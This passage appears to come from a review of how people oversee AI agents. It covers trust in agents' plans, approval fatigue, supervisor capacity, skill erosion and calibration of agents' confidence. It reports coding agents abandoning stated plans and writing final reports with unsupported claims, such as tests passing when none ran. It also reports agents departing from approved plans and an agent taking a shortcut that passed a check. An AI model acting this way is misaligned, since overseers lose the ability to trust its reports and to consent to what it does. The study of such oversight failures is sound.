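He and colleagues graded every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the plan covered the whole request with all the necessary details. Three of the agent's original plans earned a 5 and three were flawed. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that executing the plan could give a correct outcome. Their calibrated-trust score for a plan was

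- 1 if they answered yes and the grade was 5, or answered no and the grade was below 5;
- 0 otherwise.

The four groups' average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three tasks with flawed original plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three with sound ones. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would score 0 on every flawed plan and 1 on every sound one, so the gap could reflect a tendency to trust plans rather than better judgment of sound ones.

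The scores of the 127 people who could not edit show this clearly, because everyone in those two groups saw the same six plans. On average they trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the sound ones. If distrust is treated as rejection, *d'* is roughly zero. Their overall score was about 0.50, which is what random guessing would produce. The two trust rates match partly by luck, since there were only six plans and the flawed ones all belonged to tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier. Still, across all four groups, He and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.056 between a plan's grade and people's trust in it.

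Letting people edit plans did not significantly improve calibrated trust on any task, and on the alarm task calibrated trust fell. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Editing slightly improved the currency plan, raising its grade from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4, but made the three sound plans worse. The alarm plan's grade dropped from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the alarm task then succeeded less often.

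Editors' lower trust score on the alarm task may reflect damage to the plans rather than worse judgment. An editor who damages a sound plan and still trusts it drops from 1 to 0 without changing her answer. But there is little sign that editing made people more critical, as He and colleagues had expected it would. Editors found the work more demanding and were less confident in the plans, but they were no better at telling which plans to trust. One participant called the planning "really challenging" and added, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

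Editing tools let people change a step, but don't help them find the step that is wrong. The participants also had little reason to search hard. On top of their pay of £8.10 an hour, they could earn bonuses of 5p for high-quality plans and correct results, and 5p was only about 22 seconds' pay. The money the agent moved was imaginary. By the cost-benefit rule for checking, it may have been reasonable to give the plans only a quick glance.

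### Trust in the plan and trust in the outcome

A more basic problem with the calibrated-trust score is that it compares participants' predictions of whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome with a grade for the plan's text. A plan's grade and its outcome can differ a great deal, as they did for the 63 people who could neither edit nor intervene. The trust figures here are derived from those people's calibrated-trust scores.

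| Task | Plan's grade | Trusted the plan | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| 2. Pay a credit-card debt | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| 3. Book a television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| 4. Set alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| 5. Book return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On the credit-card task, the score greatly exaggerates overreliance because it counts all of the 79% who trusted the plan as miscalibrated, although the task succeeded 78% of the time and most of them were right about the outcome. It understates overreliance on the Japan trip. Trust in that plan counts as correct because the plan was sound, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. Someone reading the plan could not have foreseen that choice.

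Scoring people against outcomes instead of grades is a fairer test. If a person's answer was unrelated to how her own run turned out, the table implies that people trusted about 86% of the plans that failed and 87% of those that succeeded. So the original score is misleading for particular tasks, but correcting it does not show that people could tell good plans from bad ones.

The cut-off between grades 4 and 5 is also a poor guide to whether a plan will work. Across the experiment, plans graded 5 succeeded 66.7% of the time, and plans graded 3 or 4 succeeded 59% of the time. Plans graded 1 or 2 succeeded only 1.8% of the time, so a supervisor who wants good outcomes should worry most about these.

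The currency plan was one of these. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one main step, and the software skipped one because it could turn each main step into only one action. The tutorial had explained this rule, but to an ordinary reader the plan would have looked complete. Participants who trusted it missed a quirk of the software, whereas the traveller missed a fact about the world that she could have looked up. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often people would catch a wrong date.

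Participants in the experiment also could not reject a plan outright. Trust was measured by asking them about it, and the closest they could come to accepting a flawed plan was leaving it unrepaired when they were able to edit it. By that measure, results on the currency task were still poor, since editing raised the success rate only from zero to between 10% and 13%.

GPT-3.5-turbo is also several generations old, so its success rates should not be applied to current agents, which make fewer elementary mistakes. But better planners would not necessarily make people better reviewers. If flawed plans become rarer but look just as tidy, a supervisor has less reason to expect one and no better way to recognise it. An experiment with current agents could test whether people are any better at telling their good plans from their bad ones, preferably with participants who can reject a plan and who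 lose something if they approve a bad one.

### Whether the approved plan is the plan that runs

Even a perfect review of the plan cannot catch errors the agent makes while carrying it out. He and colleagues examined 717 cases in which the plan had a grade of 5 and found that 235 of them, about a third, ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of these failures the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in nearly all the others it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Participants who could correct actions during the run raised the success rate on the Japan trip task from about 5% to about 23%. Stepping in made a significant difference only on this task, but reviewing the plan more carefully could not have achieved the same gain.

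An agent may also leave out parts of its plan or do something else instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' stated plans with the software's own logs of what the agents did. The data came from real developers' sessions, 2,646 of which contained both a plan and a log. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps.

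That figure is rough. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted planned steps and logged actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands. If an agent planned to edit one file and edited a different one, the step still counted as done, so the method misses many substitutions. But the language model that extracted the plans sometimes listed steps that the agent had never stated. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that about one in five extracted steps had never been stated, which could make abandonment look more common than it was. The agents also announced these plans as they worked, and agents may keep more closely to a plan that a person has formally approved.

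Departing from a plan is often sensible. A coding agent may discover that a bug lies elsewhere, and a travel agent may find that a flight has sold out. In the coding sessions, how far the agent departed from the plan had no measurable relation to whether the developer later changed or removed its code. An approved plan is different because the supervisor consented to those particular steps. If the agent replaces a refundable hotel with a non-refundable one, she has not agreed to the new booking, even if it is a good one.

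She may not find out from the agent's final report either. In the coding sessions, the reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, and some included claims that the log did not support, such as that all tests had passed when the agent had not run any. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55.

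Part of that correlation comes from the way resemblance was measured. A report can come out closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent strayed from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of steps the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. Comparing the real reports with reports shuffled between sessions would show how much of the correlation remains after accounting for this effect. Until then, the short reports and the unsupported claims are better reasons for caution than the correlation.

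On the Lisbon trip, the agent departed from the plan in this way at step 4, when it dropped the organisers' discount code and paid the full hotel rate. The price difference was minor, but the rejected code was the best available clue that the dates were wrong. If the agent had been required to ask first, the traveller would have had a reason to look up the date. She had already lost the fare by then, but she could still have cancelled the room and avoided moving her colleagues' meeting.

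## Monitoring a plan while it runs

After the traveller approves the Lisbon plan, the program takes about twenty minutes to make the bookings. She works on her lecture in the meantime, occasionally glancing at the program's progress. How often she looks, and how much she takes in, depends on what else she has to do, how reliable the program has been and how often it has interrupted her unnecessarily.

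### Where a supervisor's attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and explained them largely by how people divide their attention. Complacency occurs when a supervisor's manual tasks compete with the automated one for her attention. For example, a traveller writing a lecture while an AI planner makes her bookings attends to the lecture because she can't make progress on it without writing, whereas the bookings seem to go ahead without her.

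Merritt and colleagues note that favouring the manual task over monitoring may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. If the program gets 199 bookings out of 200 right, most of the time the supervisor spends watching it is wasted. But she benefits from not watching on every run, while the harm comes only on the rare run that fails. After a month of good runs, she has repeatedly saved time by checking less and may not have seen a single failure that would prompt her to check more.

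An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) shows that competing tasks affect how well people monitor automation. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines for faults. The automation's reliability was constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant-reliability automation were substantially worse at noticing its failures than the others. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable.

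When an AI planner performs consistently well, its supervisor has little reason to check it again, whereas a changing record keeps reminding her that it can fail. Merritt and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the whole task by hand, so making a planner less reliable would be a poor way to keep its supervisor alert.

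Putting the information in front of the traveller is not enough either. Eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues review found that people who missed failures had looked less at the automated part of the screen. But when two groups of researchers moved that part to the centre of the screen, people remained complacent. The traveller can have the program's progress window open beside her lecture and still not notice that the hotel has rejected the discount code. She could also miss an uncertainty display in the same window.

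### Too much to do and too little to see

Cognitive load is the combined demand of a supervisor's tasks on her attention and working memory. When it is too high, she has to neglect something, often the automation. Her attention can also fade when she has nothing to do but watch and almost nothing happens. Psychologists call this a loss of vigilance. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching refers to this loss, and researchers have observed similar declines in semi-automated train driving, process control and the detection of cyber intrusions.

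Both problems lead people to miss failures, but they call for opposite remedies. A traveller who is writing a lecture and answering emails needs fewer demands on her attention, while one who has watched a progress bar for an hour might do better with something else to do. Young and Stanton's *Attention and automation* describes a general consensus that good performance requires balancing a task's demands with a person's resources.

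Participants in the 1993 experiment who only had to monitor did well, but a supervisor with no other work may still miss failures. The experimenters had to produce failures fairly often to measure detection, while someone watching a reliable agent may wait days for one.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested whether high load also causes automation bias. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe medicines for simulated patients. Each scenario included one medicine that would endanger the patient. In some scenarios the software warned about it. In others the software missed it and gave a false warning about a safe medicine. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong and could open a standard drug reference at any time.

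| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students with incorrect alerts therefore made many more errors of both kinds than students with no alerts. To vary the load, Lyell and colleagues gave some scenarios six pieces of information and others seventeen, and interrupted some of the shorter ones with a dose calculation. Neither change significantly affected the bias. Students with incorrect alerts missed the dangerous medicine in 79.2% of the simple scenarios and 75.0% of the complex ones.

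In 2018 Lyell's team published a second analysis of the experiment to test whether high cognitive load had caused the bias. Unexpectedly, students who missed errors had experienced significantly lower load than students who did not. Students still found the harder scenarios significantly more demanding, so the result was not due to those scenarios feeling easy.

A third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), offers a likely explanation. Software logs showed that fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when they had incorrect alerts than when they had none. In scenarios where students opened any reference, they spent 34% of their time reading references when they had no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were incorrect and 18.2% when they were correct. Students who missed errors also spent slightly less of their time on references (24.7%)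 than those who didn't (28.4%). Skipping checks saves students effort but leads to more mistakes. If this explanation is right, a supervisor who says the job is undemanding may be coping well or may have stopped checking.

These results don't refute the attention account, because making a task harder is different from adding a competing one. The students did one thing at a time, and when interrupted, they finished the calculation before going back to the prescription. But the results do count against the ideas that automation bias needs several tasks at once and that harder work always makes it worse. The study could have missed a moderate effect of load, since Lyell and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect differences of 25 percentage points or more.

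The logs also show that 45.9% of students who opened the reference for a medicine with a false alert still followed the alert, even though the reference contradicted it. This problem has little to do with how often people check, since a supervisor may open the right page and still miss the relevant information.

### When the automation does more of the work

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to see how the consequences for human performance change as automation takes over more of a task. They ranked systems by degree of automation, from gathering or filtering information, to interpreting it, to choosing an action, to carrying the action out.

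With more automation, people performed better as long as the system worked, and their workload tended to fall. But when it failed, they performed worse and had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

An AI planner is already past that point when it proposes a plan, before it books anything. A person who reads a computer's analysis of the weather still has to work out where to fly, which keeps her in touch with the situation, but a person who is given a route doesn't have to. The meta-analysis draws on older kinds of automation, so it can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be with language-model agents. It does suggest that a supervisor's workload is a misleading guide to how well she would handle a failure, because a change that lightens her work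 can also leave her less prepared.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A supervisor who runs several agents at once creates competition for her own attention. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can handle, and they estimate it from two durations. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long an agent can work acceptably without her. Interaction time, *IT*, is how long she takes to deal with it when it needs her. While one agent runs unattended, she can serve others, so the number she can handle is

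*N* = *NT* / *IT* + 1.

This formula assumes that she turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), who studied the control of several unmanned aircraft in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it for waiting. An aircraft may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. With *WT* as the total waiting time, the estimate becomes

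*N* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1.

Suppose an agent works for nine minutes before it needs a decision, and each decision takes the supervisor one minute. The first formula gives 9/1 + 1, so she can handle ten agents. If each request also waits a minute in a queue and another minute before she notices it, the second formula gives 9/3 + 1, so she can handle only four.

Even the corrected number is unsafe. With ten agents and no waiting, she would spend every minute answering requests and have no time to check anything the agents hadn't asked about. The Lisbon program, for example, never asked about the hotel's rejected discount code. An agent that fails silently appears to have a long neglect time, so the formula would give a higher number of agents per supervisor.

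Measured interaction times can also make a supervisor's capacity look too high. If the supervisor approves each request in six seconds without reading it, the first formula gives 9/0.1 + 1, or 91 agents. An employer who estimates capacity from how quickly people answer requests would assign the most agents to the people who read least. Interaction time has to include enough time to check each request properly.

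Checking a run thoroughly can take a long time. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of five cooperating agents. When asked which two birthplaces of American presidents were farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A supervisor who followed every run that closely would have no time to supervise a second team, and could probably have answered the question faster without the agents.

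### Approving one action after another

Many agents deal with this by asking permission before certain actions, so the supervisor doesn't have to follow everything. Coding agents, for example, may ask before they run a command or change a file. Most of these actions are harmless, yet each request interrupts whatever else she is doing. She can easily develop approval fatigue when requests constantly demand her attention and almost none of them reveal a problem.

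Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

As the example of Ana and Beth showed, a supervisor can approve 97% of requests without being careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect supervisor who rejected only those would approve 99.9%. The gap in approval rates between commands and plans is also hard to interpret. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, and people who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with. Still, a 39% rejection rate for plans makes it unlikely that users accept whatever the agent proposes. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, concern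 what the user wants and are usually easier to understand than shell commands.

Many users turn off some or all permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. Too many requests can therefore lead users to switch them off, and the approval rate leaves out the people who have done so.

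Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

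In some ways this is a good test of overreliance. The seeded error was rare, as it would be in real work. The sample was large enough that, if the testers are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but did not know what the study was about, so they had no special reason to look for dangerous commands.

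But the participants worked in a test environment, where a destructive command couldn't harm their own projects, so by the cost-benefit rule for checking, they had little reason to check. Developers protecting their own code might catch more dangerous commands. They also answer such requests for months, which could make them catch fewer. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a dangerous command at work.

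Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it published the study to justify changing its product. The study does not report how often testers blocked harmless commands. Without that figure, nobody can calculate *d'* or tell whether testers late in a session had become worse at recognising danger or just more willing to approve everything.

The fall from 17% to 5% is the most interesting result on approval fatigue, but also the least certain. Anthropic does not state that it randomised how many requests came before the dangerous one. If it didn't, testers who had already answered 50 requests may have differed from the rest, for example by working faster and reading less from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show the same person becoming less careful. Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the late group. If it contained 100 people,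 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Randomising the position of the dangerous command would have resolved most of these doubts with little extra work.

Some decline in checking would be reasonable even in a real project, because every harmless request is evidence that the next one will be harmless too. Suppose a developer starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for learning from experience, puts the chance that the next command is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* harmless ones, or one in 12 after ten and one in 52 after fifty. If reading a command takes 15 seconds and her time is worth €1 a minute, each reading costs 25 cents. After fifty harmless requests, reading the next command is still worthwhile if it would reliably prevent a loss of more than €13. Losing a company's database costs far more than that,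 so experience alone would not justify approving a command that might delete one without reading it. She could reasonably skim a command that only lists files.

### Whether supervising agents erodes skill

A break may cure a supervisor's fatigue, but it would not restore a lost skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them or, in their words, that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at finding evidence, questioning it and doing the task themselves, so they become worse at recognising the agent's mistakes and taking over from it. Newcomers may never acquire these skills. This extends Bainbridge's argument about process operators to people who use AI agents.

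*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Some of the research it cites is closer to the claim than the rest:

- An observational study at several hospitals examined whether endoscopists lost skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopies. This concerns professional skill directly, but the doctors were using an aid to detection, not supervising an agent, and an observational study can't easily rule out other causes.
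- A study of essay writing found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model. Less brain activity during an easier task does not show that anyone has lost an ability.
- Interviews and similar research with experienced developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are shortcuts that a skilled person might take to save time.

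None of these studies measured whether people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of supervising it. The first makes a loss of skill plausible, but the results of the other two could be explained equally well by people choosing not to check carefully even though they could.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own experiments, which come closer. People relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and this reliance made them less able to spot even obvious errors. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figures. People might also have missed the errors out of a habit of accepting answers rather than a loss of skill, and they could break a habit faster than they could relearn a skill.

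Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. This is a good reason to think that overseeing agents is harder, but a hard task doesn't necessarily erode skill, and practice at it might even build some. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They reply that people need critical judgement to use explanations and that agents weaken this judgement, but this assumes the effect in dispute. Their stronger reply is that no interface can make up for a supervisor who is tired or doesn't understand the work.

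Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could reward agents for writing confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make flaws even harder to spot. Each step is plausible, but they present the loop as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

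Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning programmers to work with or without agents for several months, then asking both groups to find the same planted errors without help. The result would probably depend on the task. The traveller needs almost no skill to look up a workshop's date, however many trips she has delegated. A programmer who has stopped reading code may find it much harder to judge a command that would alter a database.

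Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how much checking an agent's work can depend on expertise, though they did not measure whether anyone lost expertise. (Passi also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent.) They observed a computational biology team testing how well agents carry out ordinary laboratory tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated each fly's averages and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and at first passed as correct. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

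Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked this by plotting the positions of the left and right legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't move in opposite directions, something had gone wrong. He could check the graph in seconds, much faster than reading a full log, but only because he knew how flies walk.

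His check would miss an error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the legs on the plot would still alternate. An agent can introduce this error when it moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, if it overlooks the difference. The code then runs without an error message, so even an expert would need some reason to doubt the data transfer to catch the mistake.

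## Estimating how uncertain a plan is

An uncertainty estimate could prompt an expert to check a data transfer she would otherwise trust, provided the estimate is high for the transfer and low for the rest of the work. Planners can produce such estimates in several ways, but so far language-model agents are better at estimating whether something may go wrong than where.

### What can be uncertain

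Plan uncertainty is how likely a plan, or a step in it, is to fail or to miss what the user wanted. In the Lisbon trip, four things are uncertain:

- **What the user wants.** The traveller set a limit of €900 but didn't say whether she would take a 6 a.m. flight to save €80.
- **The state of the world.** The workshop already has an opening date, but the agent doesn't know it.
- **The effect of each action.** The airline may sell the last seat while the agent is filling in the form.
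- **The success of the whole plan.** This depends on the other three, and on whether the steps tend to fail together.

The agent can ask the traveller about early flights and look up the date. It can't find out in advance whether the seat will sell, but it can keep a second flight in mind. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single figure such as "70% confident" doesn't show which of these steps would help.

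In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give two scores at every step, one for how incomplete the request was and one for their confidence in the next action. If the incompleteness score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification. Half the requests lacked a detail, such as which object to move. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, agents built on GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, up from 26% when they gave only a confidence score. In a simulated shop, the same model still asked on only 11%, while GLM-4.7 asked on 83%, up from 30%. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can therefore help a good deal, but not with every model and task.

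### How planners estimate uncertainty

A classical probabilistic planner can estimate a plan's chance of success by simulation. Its model lists each action's possible outcomes and their probabilities. The planner simulates the plan, say, 1,000 times, drawing the outcomes at random, and counts the successes. If 820 runs succeed, the estimate is 82%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

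More runs would shrink that margin but could not correct a wrong model. If the model assumes the workshop opens on 12 May, the simulated traveller arrives in time in every run, even if that date is wrong. The flight planner that treated the storm forecast as certain had a similar fault. A better simulation would also vary the opening date. If a quarter of the runs used a different date, about a quarter would fail, and the date would stand out as the plan's main weakness.

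Language-model agents rarely have an explicit model of this kind. The easiest alternative is to ask the agent for its probability of success, called its stated confidence. This works with any language model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the output, and nothing ensures that it matches how often the agent succeeds.

Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a simple version that averages these probabilities over a run, leaving out the final submission, and converts the average, *z*, into a chance of success:

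chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*)).

The constants *a* and *b* are estimated from past runs with known outcomes. Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of uncertainty because they reflect wording as well as facts. A model may split probability between "12 May" and "May 12" when the date itself is not in doubt, or assign a probability near 1 to a wrong date it is copying. Many commercial providers also don't disclose these probabilities.

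A third option is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Grouping answers by meaning avoids the problem with wording, but taking five samples at each of 50 steps requires 250 generations. Repeating a whole run may be impossible because, as Lin and colleagues note, actions such as sending a message change the environment.

Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If every sample relies on last year's workshop, all five will give 12 May. Even models from different companies can make the same mistake. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether they would succeed at coding tasks. All three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and that prediction was right only 13% of the time.

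Conformal prediction turns scores into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose the travel agent has handled 99 past trips on which it had to guess a date, and the right dates are now known. For a 90% rate, the cutoff is the tenth lowest of the 99 scores it gave the right dates. If the cutoff is 0.20, the agent keeps every date that scores at least 0.20 on a new trip. With 12 May at 0.60, 19 May at 0.25 and 5 May at 0.10, it keeps the first two and asks the traveller to choose.

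The best-known early example in planning is a 2023 robot planner by Ren and colleagues. A language model proposed several next actions, conformal prediction removed the unlikely ones, and the robot asked a person for help if more than one remained. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues set the threshold from the lowest score in each sequence of steps, so the guarantee covered the whole task, not just each step.

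The 90% is an average over many trips, so this particular set doesn't necessarily have a 90% chance of being right. The 90% also holds only if new trips resemble past ones. Lin and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when each of an agent's steps depends on what it did before, unless the method allows for that dependence.

### From single steps to the whole plan

The earlier figure of 66% for a plan with eight steps at 95% each assumes that the steps fail independently. If the failures always coincide, so that either every step works or none does, the plan has a 95% chance of succeeding. If they never coincide, each step adds its own 5% risk and the chance falls to 60%. So even when all eight step estimates are accurate, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

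For two steps with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂, the exact relationship is

P(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] √[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With two steps at 95%, the result is 90.25% when *ρ* is 0 and 95% when it is 1.

Ignoring the correlation can make a plan look much less likely to succeed than it is. Suppose the guess of 12 May has a 75% chance of being right and nothing else can go wrong. The trip then has a 75% chance of success. Steps 2 to 8 all depend on the date, so each has a 75% chance of being right, but multiplying the seven figures gives 13% because it counts the same guess seven times. The correct method is to multiply the chances that each step succeeds *given that all the earlier ones did*, which here are 75% for the date and 100% for everything after it.

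Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld with an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They counted a step as an error if it increased the distance to the goal, as calculated by a built-in expert planner. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no errors, but the true figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the true figure was 27%. Multiplication underestimated the chance of an error-free run because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

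These estimates rise if the agent can recover from failures. If it notices and repairs half its failures, the eight-step plan's chance of success rises from 66% to 82% when failures are independent. If failures always coincide and the agent rescues half of the failing runs, the chance rises from 95% to 97.5%.

But a repair can use up time or money that the plan needs. In the Qwen runs that contained an error, the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal about 60% of the time, yet it completed only 10% of the tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps wasted undoing the damage, since each run was limited to 50 steps. Harder tasks probably also produce more errors, so the errors may not have caused all these failures. The traveller could face the same problem, because new flights for the right week might take her over €900.

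### Calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual success. Researchers group plans by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |success rateᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of plans in group *i* and *N* is the total. Suppose a planner makes 20 plans.

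| Stated confidence | Plans | Succeeded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 (70%) | 0.20 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0.10 |

The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is 0.15. Small samples inflate the ECE. With 100 plans spread evenly over ten groups, a perfectly calibrated planner would still have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance.

Estimates can have a low ECE without being useful. Twelve of the 20 plans succeeded, so a planner that gave every plan 60% would have an ECE of zero, but its supervisor couldn't tell which plans were more likely to fail. She also needs discrimination, meaning that successful plans tend to get higher estimates than failed ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The planner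 that always gives 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, while the planner in the table has an AUROC of 0.60 despite its worse calibration.

### How overconfident agents are

Kaddour and colleagues gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of large changes to real software. Separate copies of each model, which could read the files but not run code, estimated the chance of success. Some copies made the estimate before the work began. Others judged the finished code, with instructions either to assess whether it was correct or to look for bugs.

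| Model | Actual success | Estimate before starting | Estimate after, assessing correctness | Estimate after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high. The estimates also distinguished successes from failures poorly, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58 for the copies that assessed correctness. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 0.53 to 0.64, even though they used less information. But each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so chance could explain these differences.

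Telling the models to look for bugs reduced the ECE for all three, for example from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT. But GPT's estimates fell by about 11 points for successful code and 12 for failed code, so the instruction only made it more cautious, as the uncertainty display did with Clara. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points for successful code and 18 for failed code, and Claude's by 8 and 16. These larger drops for failed code would mean that both models got better at telling it from successful code, but neither difference was statistically significant.

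Claude's confidence during the work was no better a guide to whether it would succeed. Its average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell at least as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A supervisor who stepped in whenever confidence fell would have interrupted many runs that were going to succeed.

Matsnev's results for GPT-5.1 are similar. Across three ways of asking for confidence and five sets of 100 tasks, including shopping, household chores and websites, the ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Agents were overconfident in every combination.

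Matsnev also found that a combined score can appear to detect failure even when the confidences behind it are worthless. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, and forty multiply to 1.5%, so a product ranks long runs below short ones whatever the agent reports. In ALFWorld, failing runs are usually longer. Products of the real confidences had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, and products of random numbers did about as well, at 0.92 to 0.94. Dividing one by the number of steps scored 0.96 to 0.99.

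(Matsnev describes the combined score as a geometric mean, which should largely cancel the effect of length, but the figures look like plain products. On tasks with a success rate of 57.5%, the random scores had an ECE of about 0.57, as they would if nearly all were close to zero. Geometric means of random numbers would average about 0.4.)

The number of steps an agent has taken is still a useful warning sign, and it needs no confidence estimate. Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated chances of finishing a task with a forecast based only on step count. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, the step-count forecast had an AUROC of 0.77, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so higher confidence tended to accompany failure. However, which measure predicts better depends on the task. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions in about three steps each, its stated confidence distinguished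 successes from failures better than step count did, though it was badly calibrated.

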